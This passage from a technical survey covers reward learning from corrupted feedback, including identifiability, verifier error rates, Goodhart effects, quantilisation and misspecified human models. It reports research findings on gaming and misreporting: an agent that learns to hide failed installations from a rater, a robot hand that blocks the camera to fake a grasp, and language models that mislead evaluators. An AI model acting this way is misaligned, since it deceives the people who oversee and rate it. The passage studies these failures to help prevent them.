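Everitt and colleagues prove that with *n* risky states, the long-run loss can be 1 − 1/*n* per step, both for this Bayesian agent and for one that simply maximises the observed reward. The result holds even if high true rewards are common. It requires the Bayesian agent to strictly prefer one state, which it does for almost every choice of starting probabilities. This is a worst case, and if states were corrupted at random, the preferred state would usually be uncorrupted. In their examples, however, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, so the worst case matters. Quantilisation, which chooses at random among high-scoring states, reduces the worst-case loss without identifying the reward.

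### Feedback about one state from another

The Bayesian agent fails because it observes each state's reward only while in that state. A robot that learns about the shower only in the shower never receives evidence that contradicts the broken sensor. It could get such evidence by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is valuable. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback.

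They assume that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, and not on which state the report describes. Every report received in a safe state is correct, and at most *q* risky states ever produce wrong reports. The agent can then learn all the true rewards in a finite expected number of steps if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can receive reports about it in at least one safe state.
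- The agent can receive reports about it in more than 2*q* states.

Under the second condition, at most *q* of at least 2*q* + 1 reports are wrong, so the majority is right. The theorem also requires a single finite limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other by the best route, and this limit must hold in every world the agent considers possible. There must be countably many such worlds, all with the same states and actions.

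The proof gives a very loose upper limit on the time needed. With ten states, four actions and a maximum expected travel time of five steps, the limit is about 21 billion steps. The theorem is therefore useful for showing when identification is possible, but not for estimating how quickly an agent would achieve it.

The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, at most one of which is corrupt. In each state, the agent receives reports that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Each reward has only two sources, fewer than the conditions require (more than 2*q*), but the sources agree. Any other rewards would mean that both states were corrupt, so the agent can identify the true ones. If the two sources disagreed, it could not tell which was right. An agent that observed only its current state's reward would be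 left with three possibilities for the two rewards: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, information about a state's reward comes only from that state. The conditions therefore hold only if every state is safe or *q* is zero. Everitt and colleagues consider it more realistic to meet them with stories, which can describe any state from almost anywhere, or with occasional careful evaluations by people in a safe place. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable because it mainly provides information about nearby states.

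By the same majority argument, if at most *q* of 2*q* + 1 graders are wrong about any answer, the majority is always right. But the theorem was designed for faulty sensors, and Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. Graders also tend to share mistakes, as the panels of judges did. In one set of tests, Rao and Callison-Burch gave four automated judges items with more than two possible grades. All four were wrong on 45.8 per cent of items from ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, and on 11.9 to 30.3 per cent of items from other datasets, so no majority rule could recover the right grade for those items.

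Another assumption is that corrupt rewards stand out sharply. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) proves that an agent can detect corrupt states and learn the best behaviour if the corruption is "spiky" enough in this sense. The algorithm worked in two simple simulated environments. A bonus that grows smoothly with answer length would not stand out sharply.

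### What feedback can refute

A developer can sometimes show that a bound is false without knowing any true reward. If every score is within *B* of the true reward, and the true reward doesn't change, two scores for the same answer can't differ by more than 2*B*. So if a rater gives an answer a 5 on Monday and an 8 on Friday, at least one of those scores is off by 1.5 points or more, and a bound of one point is false.

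Two sources can also conflict. Suppose one rater is assumed to be at most one point off, and another at most half a point off. If the first gives an answer a 7 and the second gives it a 9, the reward must be between 6 and 8 and also between 8.5 and 9.5. No reward satisfies both limits, so the identified set is empty and at least one bound is wrong, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

The same test applies to error rates. If a judge accepts between 90 and 95 per cent of good answers and between 10 and 20 per cent of bad ones, it must accept between 10 and 95 per cent of any large set of answers, whatever share of them is good. If it accepts only 5 per cent of a system's answers, the assumed rates don't hold for that system. The data can also show that an assumed contamination rate is too low. If genuine verdicts on an answer never vary but 15 per cent of the observed ones differ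 from the rest, at least 15 per cent of the verdicts on that answer are contaminated. With limited data, the developer must allow for chance in these last two tests.

Logical contradictions can reveal errors that several judges share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs consisting of a claim and its negation, exactly one of which is false. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is false. If two models both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. If this happens for 8 per cent of pairs, the two models share an error on at least 8 per cent of the false claims. The true figure could be higher, because the test doesn't detect an error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

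Agreement between repeated scores, or between raters, doesn't confirm a noise bound. If a rater adds three points to every score, the rater's repeated scores may agree perfectly with each other and with those of a colleague who does the same. The learner would see the same scores if the answers really deserved three points more.

Repeated approval can be misleading for the same reason. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a system that returns an answer only if every check in a series accepts it, and lets the chance of wrongly accepting a bad answer vary from one answer to another. The verifier described earlier always accepts 5 per cent of bad answers and accepts the others 10 per cent of the time, for an average of 14.5 per cent. Three checks with this verifier let through 5.1 per cent of bad answers, nearly all of them from the group it always accepts.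 If errors were independent at the average rate, three checks would let through only 0.3 per cent.

### What trusted labels can support

To support a bound, a developer needs trusted labels, which are judgements reliable enough to treat as the true reward. They play the same role as safe states, and trusting them is an assumption. They also make it possible to calibrate a judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's estimated error rates to convert the highest failure rate a developer will tolerate into a threshold for the failure rate the judge reports. If the judge flags 90 per cent of failures and 20 per cent of successes, a tolerance of 5 per cent becomes a threshold of 23.5 per cent.

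A sample of labels can't prove that errors never exceed a certain size. Suppose a developer compares 300 randomly chosen scores with trusted labels and finds no error above one point. If 1 per cent of all scores had larger errors, a sample of this size would still contain none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that at most about 1 per cent of scores have errors above one point. This is a size bound for most scores combined with a contamination rate for the rest, which is weaker than a size bound for all scores.

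A noise bound estimated from a sample holds only for the kinds of answers in that sample. A verifier may catch nearly all the mistakes that researchers insert into correct solutions and still miss the ones that a particular model tends to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* therefore recommends measuring how often the verifier accepts the model's own errors, rather than artificial errors or those of other models.

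### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses a case in which the rater's errors depend on what the agent chooses to show. The agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics processors. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can run the installation with error messages suppressed. The table shows the possible results after the drivers are installed, for one choice of the example's numbers.

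| What happens | What the log shows about CUDA | True reward | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails openly | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| The agent doesn't try | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

When the log shows nothing, the rater considers a hidden failure and no attempt equally likely, so it estimates the reward as the average of −5 and 1. Suppose the installation works half the time. With normal logging, the true reward for an attempt and the rater's estimate both average 3.5. If the agent suppresses errors, the true average falls to 3, but the average estimate rises to 4.5, so training on this rater's feedback teaches the agent to hide its failures. With these rewards, the agent would stop hiding them only if the rater believed that more than five in six logs that show nothing came from hidden failures.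 In simulated training runs, the agent's behaviour switched at the thresholds the theory predicts.

Trusted labels might not have revealed the problem. If the developer had checked only attempts with normal logging, they would have found no rater errors. After training, the rater would be wrong by three points on half the attempts. The last two rows of the table are also an example of the two-worlds construction, because their true rewards differ by six points and errors of three points in opposite directions make their estimates equal.

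A very suspicious rater causes a different failure. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should not try it. If the rater thinks that 90 per cent of silent logs conceal a failure, stopping has an estimated value of −4.4. An open attempt has an estimated value of −2.5, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that at least one of these two effects occurs when the log depends only on what happened and training on such feedback leads to worse behaviour than training on the true reward would. Either the rater overestimates the agent more than before, or the agent gives up true reward and the rater underestimates it less.

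If a learner knows exactly what the rater sees and believes, it can correct for some of this, but not always all of it. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of their rewards from the feedback. An average of 11 is consistent with a reward of 11 for each case, but also with 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with errors suppressed. A learner that chose the second pair would value suppression at 8 and normal logging at −1.5, so it would still hide failures.

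In general, feedback can't rule out changes to the rewards that keep the rater's expected value the same for everything the rater might see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* compares standard training with a version that models the rater's beliefs correctly, in four simulated cases. Standard training found the best behaviour in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. One of those three successes was luck, because the feedback didn't determine the best behaviour. In a similar example, about installing a different package, other runs provide the missing information and remove the ambiguity. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

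Specifying a person's beliefs about every step of a long task is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about a few features, such as whether the software works and whether the agent hid an error. The value of a run is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person cares about it. The learner can identify the value of every possible run if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. If the rater always believes that two features occur in the same proportion to each other, the feedback can't separate their values. Showing the rater some runs in full could separate them.

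Lang and Forré also prove that the learner's model of the rater can be inexact, as long as it satisfies this condition and can represent every set of values and feedback that the true beliefs allow. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested this preliminary proposal.

### Error rates that change as models improve

A verifier's error rates can also change when nobody hides anything, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models both as solution writers and as verifiers without an answer key. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 32 to 83 per cent.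 If it accepted 95 per cent of correct solutions from both models, *J* would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

The same pattern appeared for nearly all the verifiers, and in general knowledge and language reasoning as well as mathematics. The comparison included only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the pattern doesn't arise from stronger models failing on different problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

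Using a stronger verifier helped little when the solutions came from strong models; GPT-4o then had little advantage over a 7-billion-parameter verifier. False-negative rates also depend on how hard the questions are. As Gupta and Joshi note, verifiers in this study rejected 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. A developer who makes the training questions harder may therefore break a bound on false negatives as well.

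These results compare different models, not one model at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi point out that, for verifiers with an answer key, this kind of change in error rates during training is still only a hypothesis. The evidence for other kinds of reward is more direct. In one experiment they describe, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 per cent. A strong judge showed no such trend. In another experiment, the model's own most common answer served as the answer key. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

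Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on answers from the model being trained, at the start and end of training. Checks during training are also worthwhile, because a final check can detect a violation of the bound only after the model has learned from the wrong rewards.

### Random and regular errors by human raters

People disagree about how much such failures matter for training on human ratings. Optimists point out that neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. For example, a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the right label is still the most common for each digit, at 14 per cent of the total, while each wrong one makes up less than 10 per cent. By analogy, optimists argue, mistakes by human raters should make a trained model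 only slightly worse.

Human errors follow patterns. If people labelled 60 per cent of sevens as ones, a network trained on those labels would learn to call a seven a one, even though only about 6 per cent of all labels would be wrong. Raters also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring confident answers, and a learner that predicts their ratings perfectly has learned these patterns too. A system that then maximises the predicted ratings will favour the answers that raters overrate.

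The reply is correct that, even with unlimited data, ratings with a consistent bias identify the biased reward and not the true one. People still disagree about how far practical training goes towards exploiting the bias. Language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting text, and developers then train them on ratings to a limited extent, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Optimists expect this to keep the model close to ordinary, sensible behaviour. Pessimists answer that a model trained on so much human writing has also learned how people can be misled, which makes raters' errors easier to exploit.

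A 2020 experiment on summarising text by Stiennon and colleagues gives both sides some support, because moderate training on an imperfect reward helped but further training did harm. As they weakened the penalty, the predicted ratings kept rising, while people's actual preference for the summaries first rose and then fell.

Lang and Forré recount a well-known example of exploited errors, in which a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes earned approval by placing itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback misled people with limited time or expertise into believing that the models' answers and programs were better than they were. The language models had first learned from human text, so the experiment avoids the objection optimists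 raise about the robot hand, which is that it learned from rewards alone.

Methods designed to cope with random noise may also do poorly when errors are systematic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of learning from preferences in which errors that depended on features of the options greatly weakened a leading noise-resistant method in some settings. A method with no special protection against noise often did better.

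A developer with trusted labels can look for regular errors by training a model to predict, from each answer, the difference between its rating and its trusted label. If the predictions beat chance on new answers, the errors are at least partly regular. If they don't, the raters may still have a bias that the model failed to detect, or one that affects only answers no system has produced yet.

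## Choosing actions when the reward is only partly identified

A learner often has to choose an action before it knows the reward exactly. If the error in its reward estimates is bounded for every action it might choose, the reward it can lose by choosing wrongly is also bounded.

Suppose the learned reward of each available answer is within *B* of the true one, and the learner picks the answer with the highest learned reward. The learned reward can understate the best answer by at most *B* and overstate the chosen one by at most *B*, so

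true reward of the chosen answer

≥ learned reward of the chosen answer − *B*

≥ learned reward of the best answer − *B*

≥ true reward of the best answer − 2*B*

The middle step holds because the learner chose the answer with the highest learned reward. The regret is therefore at most 2*B*, and it can be that large. For example, if *B* is 1, an answer worth 6 and an answer worth 4 may both have a learned reward of 5, and a learner that picks the second loses two points.

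The same argument gives a slightly stronger result. The loss is at most the rater's error on the chosen answer minus the rater's error on the best answer, where overrating counts as positive. If the rater only overrates, by up to *B*, the loss is therefore at most *B*.

If a task has *H* steps and the learned reward is off by at most *B* per step, each policy's learned return is within *BH* of its true return. Choosing the policy with the highest learned return therefore loses at most 2*BH* in true return compared with the best policy. The loss can reach this limit when the learned reward overrates every step of a bad policy by *B* and underrates every step of the best one by *B*. With *B* = 0.1 and *H* = 50, the limit is 10 points.

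### Errors that are small only on average

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as an average over a sample, which gives no such guarantee. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about all but one in 10,000 answers and overrates that one by 10 points. Its average error is 0.001. Using this average as *B* would imply that the learner loses at most 0.002. But a learner that searches for the highest score may choose the overrated answer and lose almost 10 points. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which training on a reward lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

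As with a verifier's error rate, the error on a single answer can be as large as the average error divided by that answer's share of the data. Here that is 0.001/0.0001, or 10 points. A uniform bound must hold for every answer, so it depends on the share of the rarest one.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues worked out the consequences in a paper for the 2025 ICML conference on machine learning. They measure average error as a fraction of the reward's range, and regret as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst possible behaviour. A data distribution is safe, in their terms, if every reward function with an average error of at most ε on it leads to behaviour with regret below a chosen limit *L*. Any distribution that includes every possible action in every situation is safe if ε is small enough. For a single choice between answers, it is enough that

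ε < (share of the rarest answer) × *L* / √2

They also prove that this condition is at most a factor of √2 stricter than necessary. If the rarest answer makes up a millionth of the data and the developer will accept a regret of 10 per cent, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range, which no reward model for language is likely to achieve.

For a fixed ε, many data distributions are unsafe. Suppose some bad way of behaving uses only actions that together make up less than ε of the data. A learned reward can give all those actions the top score and be right about everything else. Its average error is still below ε, but the bad behaviour looks best. If there are at least 1/ε bad ways of behaving that have no actions in common, no data distribution can cover them all well enough to be safe. With an average error of 1 per cent, a hundred are enough. Fluri and colleagues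 imagine a chatbot that answers a question about bomb-making with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such an answer would hardly ever appear in the training data, and there are many other odd styles.

The usual penalty for departing from the starting model doesn't remove the problem. With accurate enough data on every action, penalised training is guaranteed to improve on the starting model, unless that model is already optimal once the penalty is counted. But Fluri and colleagues prove that, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, data from the starting model are unsafe if every prompt has some bad response that this model is sufficiently unlikely to give. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity, so switching entirely to a one-in-a-million response adds about 14 units to it. The reward model can be very wrong about that response with almost no effect on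 its average error.

These are worst-case results, because one bad reward function makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often do much better than the worst case, and they leave open how many real failures arise in this way. They also found an exact test of safety for training without a penalty. The test is a set of linear inequalities, but calculating them requires the true reward.

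Two papers from late 2026 qualify this picture without overturning the theorems. The first concerns how to measure the loss. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that comparing an outcome with the best possible result doesn't distinguish disappointment from harm, and that the worst possible result describes a malicious system, not a misaligned one. Suppose the best behaviour is worth 100, the worst −1,000, and using no system at all 60. A regret of 5 per cent of the range from worst to best is 55 points, which leaves 45. That is less than 60, so the system does harm even though its regret is small. They propose using two other reference points, the value without the system and the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first towards the second.

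The other paper, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), lets the developer choose which answers to label. It defines a coverage factor for the range of models that penalised training can produce, and uses that range to guide the choice. The data then don't have to cover every conceivable answer, the requirement that makes Fluri and colleagues' condition so strict.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A developer who can't bound the errors may still know how quickly large errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask whether the usual penalty, the KL divergence, keeps the error from doing damage. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for an answer and the starting model's, averaged over the trained model's answers.

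An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose we change a model so that it gives a total probability of 10/*t* to answers that the reward model overrates by more than *t* points. This adds at least 10 points to its average learned reward. The table shows the penalty for this change if the starting model produces such answers with probability exp(−*t*), a light tail, or exp(−√*t*), a heavy one.

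| Overrating *t* | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi (order 2), heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.09 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 977 |
| 100,000,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 9,968 |

With a light tail, gaining the 10 points always takes about 10 units of KL. With a heavy tail, the model can gain them with almost no KL by giving increasingly overrated answers less and less often.

Kwa and colleagues prove in general that, for any heavy-tailed learned reward, there are models with an arbitrarily high average learned reward and a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, these models get no more of it on average than the starting model does. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The result doesn't require the error to be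 independent of the true reward. However, it shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty may well produce a different model.

Kwa and colleagues make more assumptions for their favourable result, which is that the true reward of the optimal model grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. They assume that the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and that the true reward has no upper limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice.

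Errors of limited size are never heavy-tailed, so a size bound rules out catastrophic Goodhart in this sense, but ordinary failure is still possible. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can never be off by more than 1, yet training on it can still end with almost all answers being bad, as in the earlier example of always-accepted answers.

The evidence on real reward models is limited but mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A language model that used the best text they found in 1 per cent of its answers would gain less than 0.03 points, which is little for the KL divergence of 13.35 it would incur. Light-tailed scores are evidence that the errors are light-tailed too, but not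 proof.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They show that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises these results and adds a benign case, in which optimisation keeps helping. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the true reward and the error are independent. It finds that when the true reward is light-tailed and the error heavy-tailed, dependence can produce the strong form, whereas independence gave only the weak one.

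The second direction is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence. The order-2 version averages the probability ratios before taking the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios dominate the result. As the last column of the table shows, the penalty for the same trick now increases with *t*. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the tail is no heavier than exp(−*t*^θ) for some positive θ, up to scale, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence caps the rise in the average learned reward. They also prove a cap for best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. This cap grows only as a power of log *n*.

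Both caps concern the learned reward and don't guarantee that the true reward improves. Zhang and colleagues rely on experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as evidence that it does. Common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they stretched the training rewards to create heavy tails. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept the two scores more closely in line. The stronger reward model has errors of its own, so this is indirect evidence about true quality. Developers have mostly stayed with KL, which was still the most popular choice in 2026 according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

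### Two rules for an identified set

When the learner knows a range for each option's reward, and the ranges differ in width, the highest estimate is no longer the obvious choice. Suppose three options have these identified sets, and the true rewards may be any combination of values within them:

| Option | Lowest reward | Highest reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
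| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

The learner can choose the option with the highest worst-case reward, which is C, worth at least 0.5. Or it can choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is B. An option's regret is largest when its own reward is as low as possible and another option's is as high as possible. B could turn out to be the worst of the three, but then the learner loses at most 0.3, whereas choosing C could mean missing a reward of 0.9.

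Choosing the option with the best worst case suits a developer who must keep the reward above some floor, such as a minimum standard of safety. But this rule ignores how good an option might be, so it would still pick C if B could be worth 100. The regret rule takes possible high rewards into account, but it may accept an outcome below the floor. It also has an advantage when the feedback consists of comparisons, which leave a constant added to every reward undetermined. No option then has a known worst case, but regrets can still be calculated because the constant cancels out.

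The two rules agree if every reading has the same error limit, *B*. Every range then extends *B* above and below its reading, so the action with the highest reading has both the best worst case and the smallest worst-case regret. Once the learner has seen the readings, it can lower the bound on its regret from 2*B* to 2*B* minus the gap between the top two readings, or to zero if that is negative. With readings of 7 and 6.5 and a limit of one point, the learner can lose at most 1.5 points.

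### Searching the set for the worst case

In practice, the identified set rarely consists of a separate interval for each reward, because one piece of feedback may constrain many rewards at once. Lazzati and Metelli note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and act as if it were the true one, without estimating how large the resulting loss might be. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over the set. When the application is planning, the loss is regret, so this is the same as the regret rule. The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for that application. If it is too large, the developer must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

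The Rob-ReL algorithm handles one application, measuring how much better one way of behaving is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that fit the feedback and reports the midpoint, so the worst-case error is half the distance between them. It finds each extreme by repeatedly adjusting a candidate reward and raising the penalty on any piece of feedback that the candidate contradicts.

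In one illustration, Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. Different items lie on each side of a road, and the learner must estimate how strongly she prefers driving on the right to driving on the left. The true difference in value is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrow it to between −0.62 and 1.02, so the algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been off by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the learner still can't tell which side Alice prefers.

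Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the algorithm gets within any chosen distance of the smallest worst-case loss, using data and computation that grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every piece of feedback by some margin. The method can use demonstrations from an expert directly when there is a known bound on how far the expert's return falls below the best possible return. However, it treats every comparison as correct, so one mistaken comparison can exclude the true reward from the set.

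If the goal is to estimate the reward itself, the best estimate may lie outside the identified set. Suppose an answer is worth either 4 or 7 points and we can't tell which from the feedback. An estimate of 5.5 is certainly wrong, but only by 1.5 points, whereas an estimate of 4 or 7 could be off by 3.

### Choosing at random among high scorers

A learner can sometimes reduce its worst-case regret by randomising. In the example with three options, tossing a coin to choose between B and C lowers the largest expected regret from 0.3 to 0.2, because no single set of rewards makes both choices very bad.

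Quantilisation applies this idea to options with corrupt rewards. The agent of Everitt and colleagues visits every state, then picks at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Their bound on its regret requires three conditions:

- At most *q* of the *n* states are corrupt.
- The agent can reach every state and remain in any of them.
- High rewards are common, in the sense that for every δ, at most a share δ of the risky states is worth less than δ. At least half, for example, must be worth 0.5 or more.

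At least (1 − δ)*n* states then pass the threshold, and at most *q* of these are corrupt. In the worst case the corrupt ones are worth nothing and the others exactly δ, so the agent's average reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − *q* / ((1 − δ)*n*))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(*q*/*n*), which limits the long-run regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))²

If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. In the earlier example, where two of the ten states are corrupt, it is at most 0.69. That is still poor, but the Bayesian agent's regret could be 0.9.

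The agent must randomise over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that occasionally acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses each state with equal probability.

Few real tasks let an agent collect high rewards by staying in one state. For other tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a general version that chooses between policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, so that one corrupt state can't supply rewards to all of them. They describe it as unsuitable for practical use because the agent would first have to evaluate every fixed policy.

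A similar calculation applies to a language model's answers, and it requires a bound only on the average error. Suppose the learner samples answers from the starting model and picks at random from the top-scoring 1 per cent. No answer then becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so the average error on the chosen answers is at most 100 times the average error on all of them. For the reward model with an average error of 0.001, that is at most 0.1 points, whereas the error can reach 10 points if the learner searches for the single highest score. The drawback is that the learner also gives up the very best answers when their scores are correct.

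### When the model of the human is wrong

All these rules take the identified set as given, but the set depends on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small mistake in those assumptions matters when a program infers rewards from demonstrations.

In the worst case, a tiny error in the learner's model of human choices can lead it to a badly wrong conclusion about the reward. Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter, also between 0 and 1, determines which numbers they value. The learner assumes that people usually choose numbers they value highly, so when it sees the person choose 0.99, it concludes that the parameter is close to 1. But the person might behave exactly as the learner assumes, except that when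 their parameter is below 0.001, they are a billion times as likely as expected to choose a number in a minuscule band around 0.99. If the band is narrow enough, they still almost never choose from it, so the learner's model is nearly perfect. Yet the choice of 0.99 is overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001.

Hong and colleagues prove that a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation and still produce a squared error in the inferred reward parameters of more than half the maximum. Such a person exists for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. They consider this case unlikely in practice, because the person would have to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

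Their positive result rules out such quirks. It assumes that the probability of each action, under both the real person and the model, is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, as a parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. The expected squared error of the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/*c*) × (average KL divergence of the person's behaviour from the model)

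where *c* measures the strength of the log-concavity. The error grows linearly only in its squared form, so halving the distance from the true parameters may take a model with a quarter of the divergence. The condition can also fail without any contrivance, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it does.

The KL divergence can be bounded for two common biases: misjudging what one's actions will cause and caring too little about the future. Each bound is proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of only 0.01 in the person's beliefs about what happens next gives a bound of 10, which is too loose to guarantee much.

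The experiments are more encouraging. In simple grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed model of the demonstrator became more accurate. This also held for a demonstrator trained to imitate ten real players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. In each case the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed that a correct model of the human would identify it.

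*Human irrationality* (2021) found that ignoring a person's bias and using the standard noisily rational model damaged reward inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did when the learner had the correct model. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A learner that assumes they saw both infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

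A small error in the inferred parameters guarantees low regret only if the learner also knows a limit on how strongly the rewards depend on them. If moving the parameters by a distance *d* changes no reward by more than *Kd*, then with parameters within *d* of the truth, every learned reward is off by at most *Kd*, and choosing the action with the highest one loses at most 2*Kd*. Without such a limit, as Hong and colleagues point out, some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned and true rewards into large losses.
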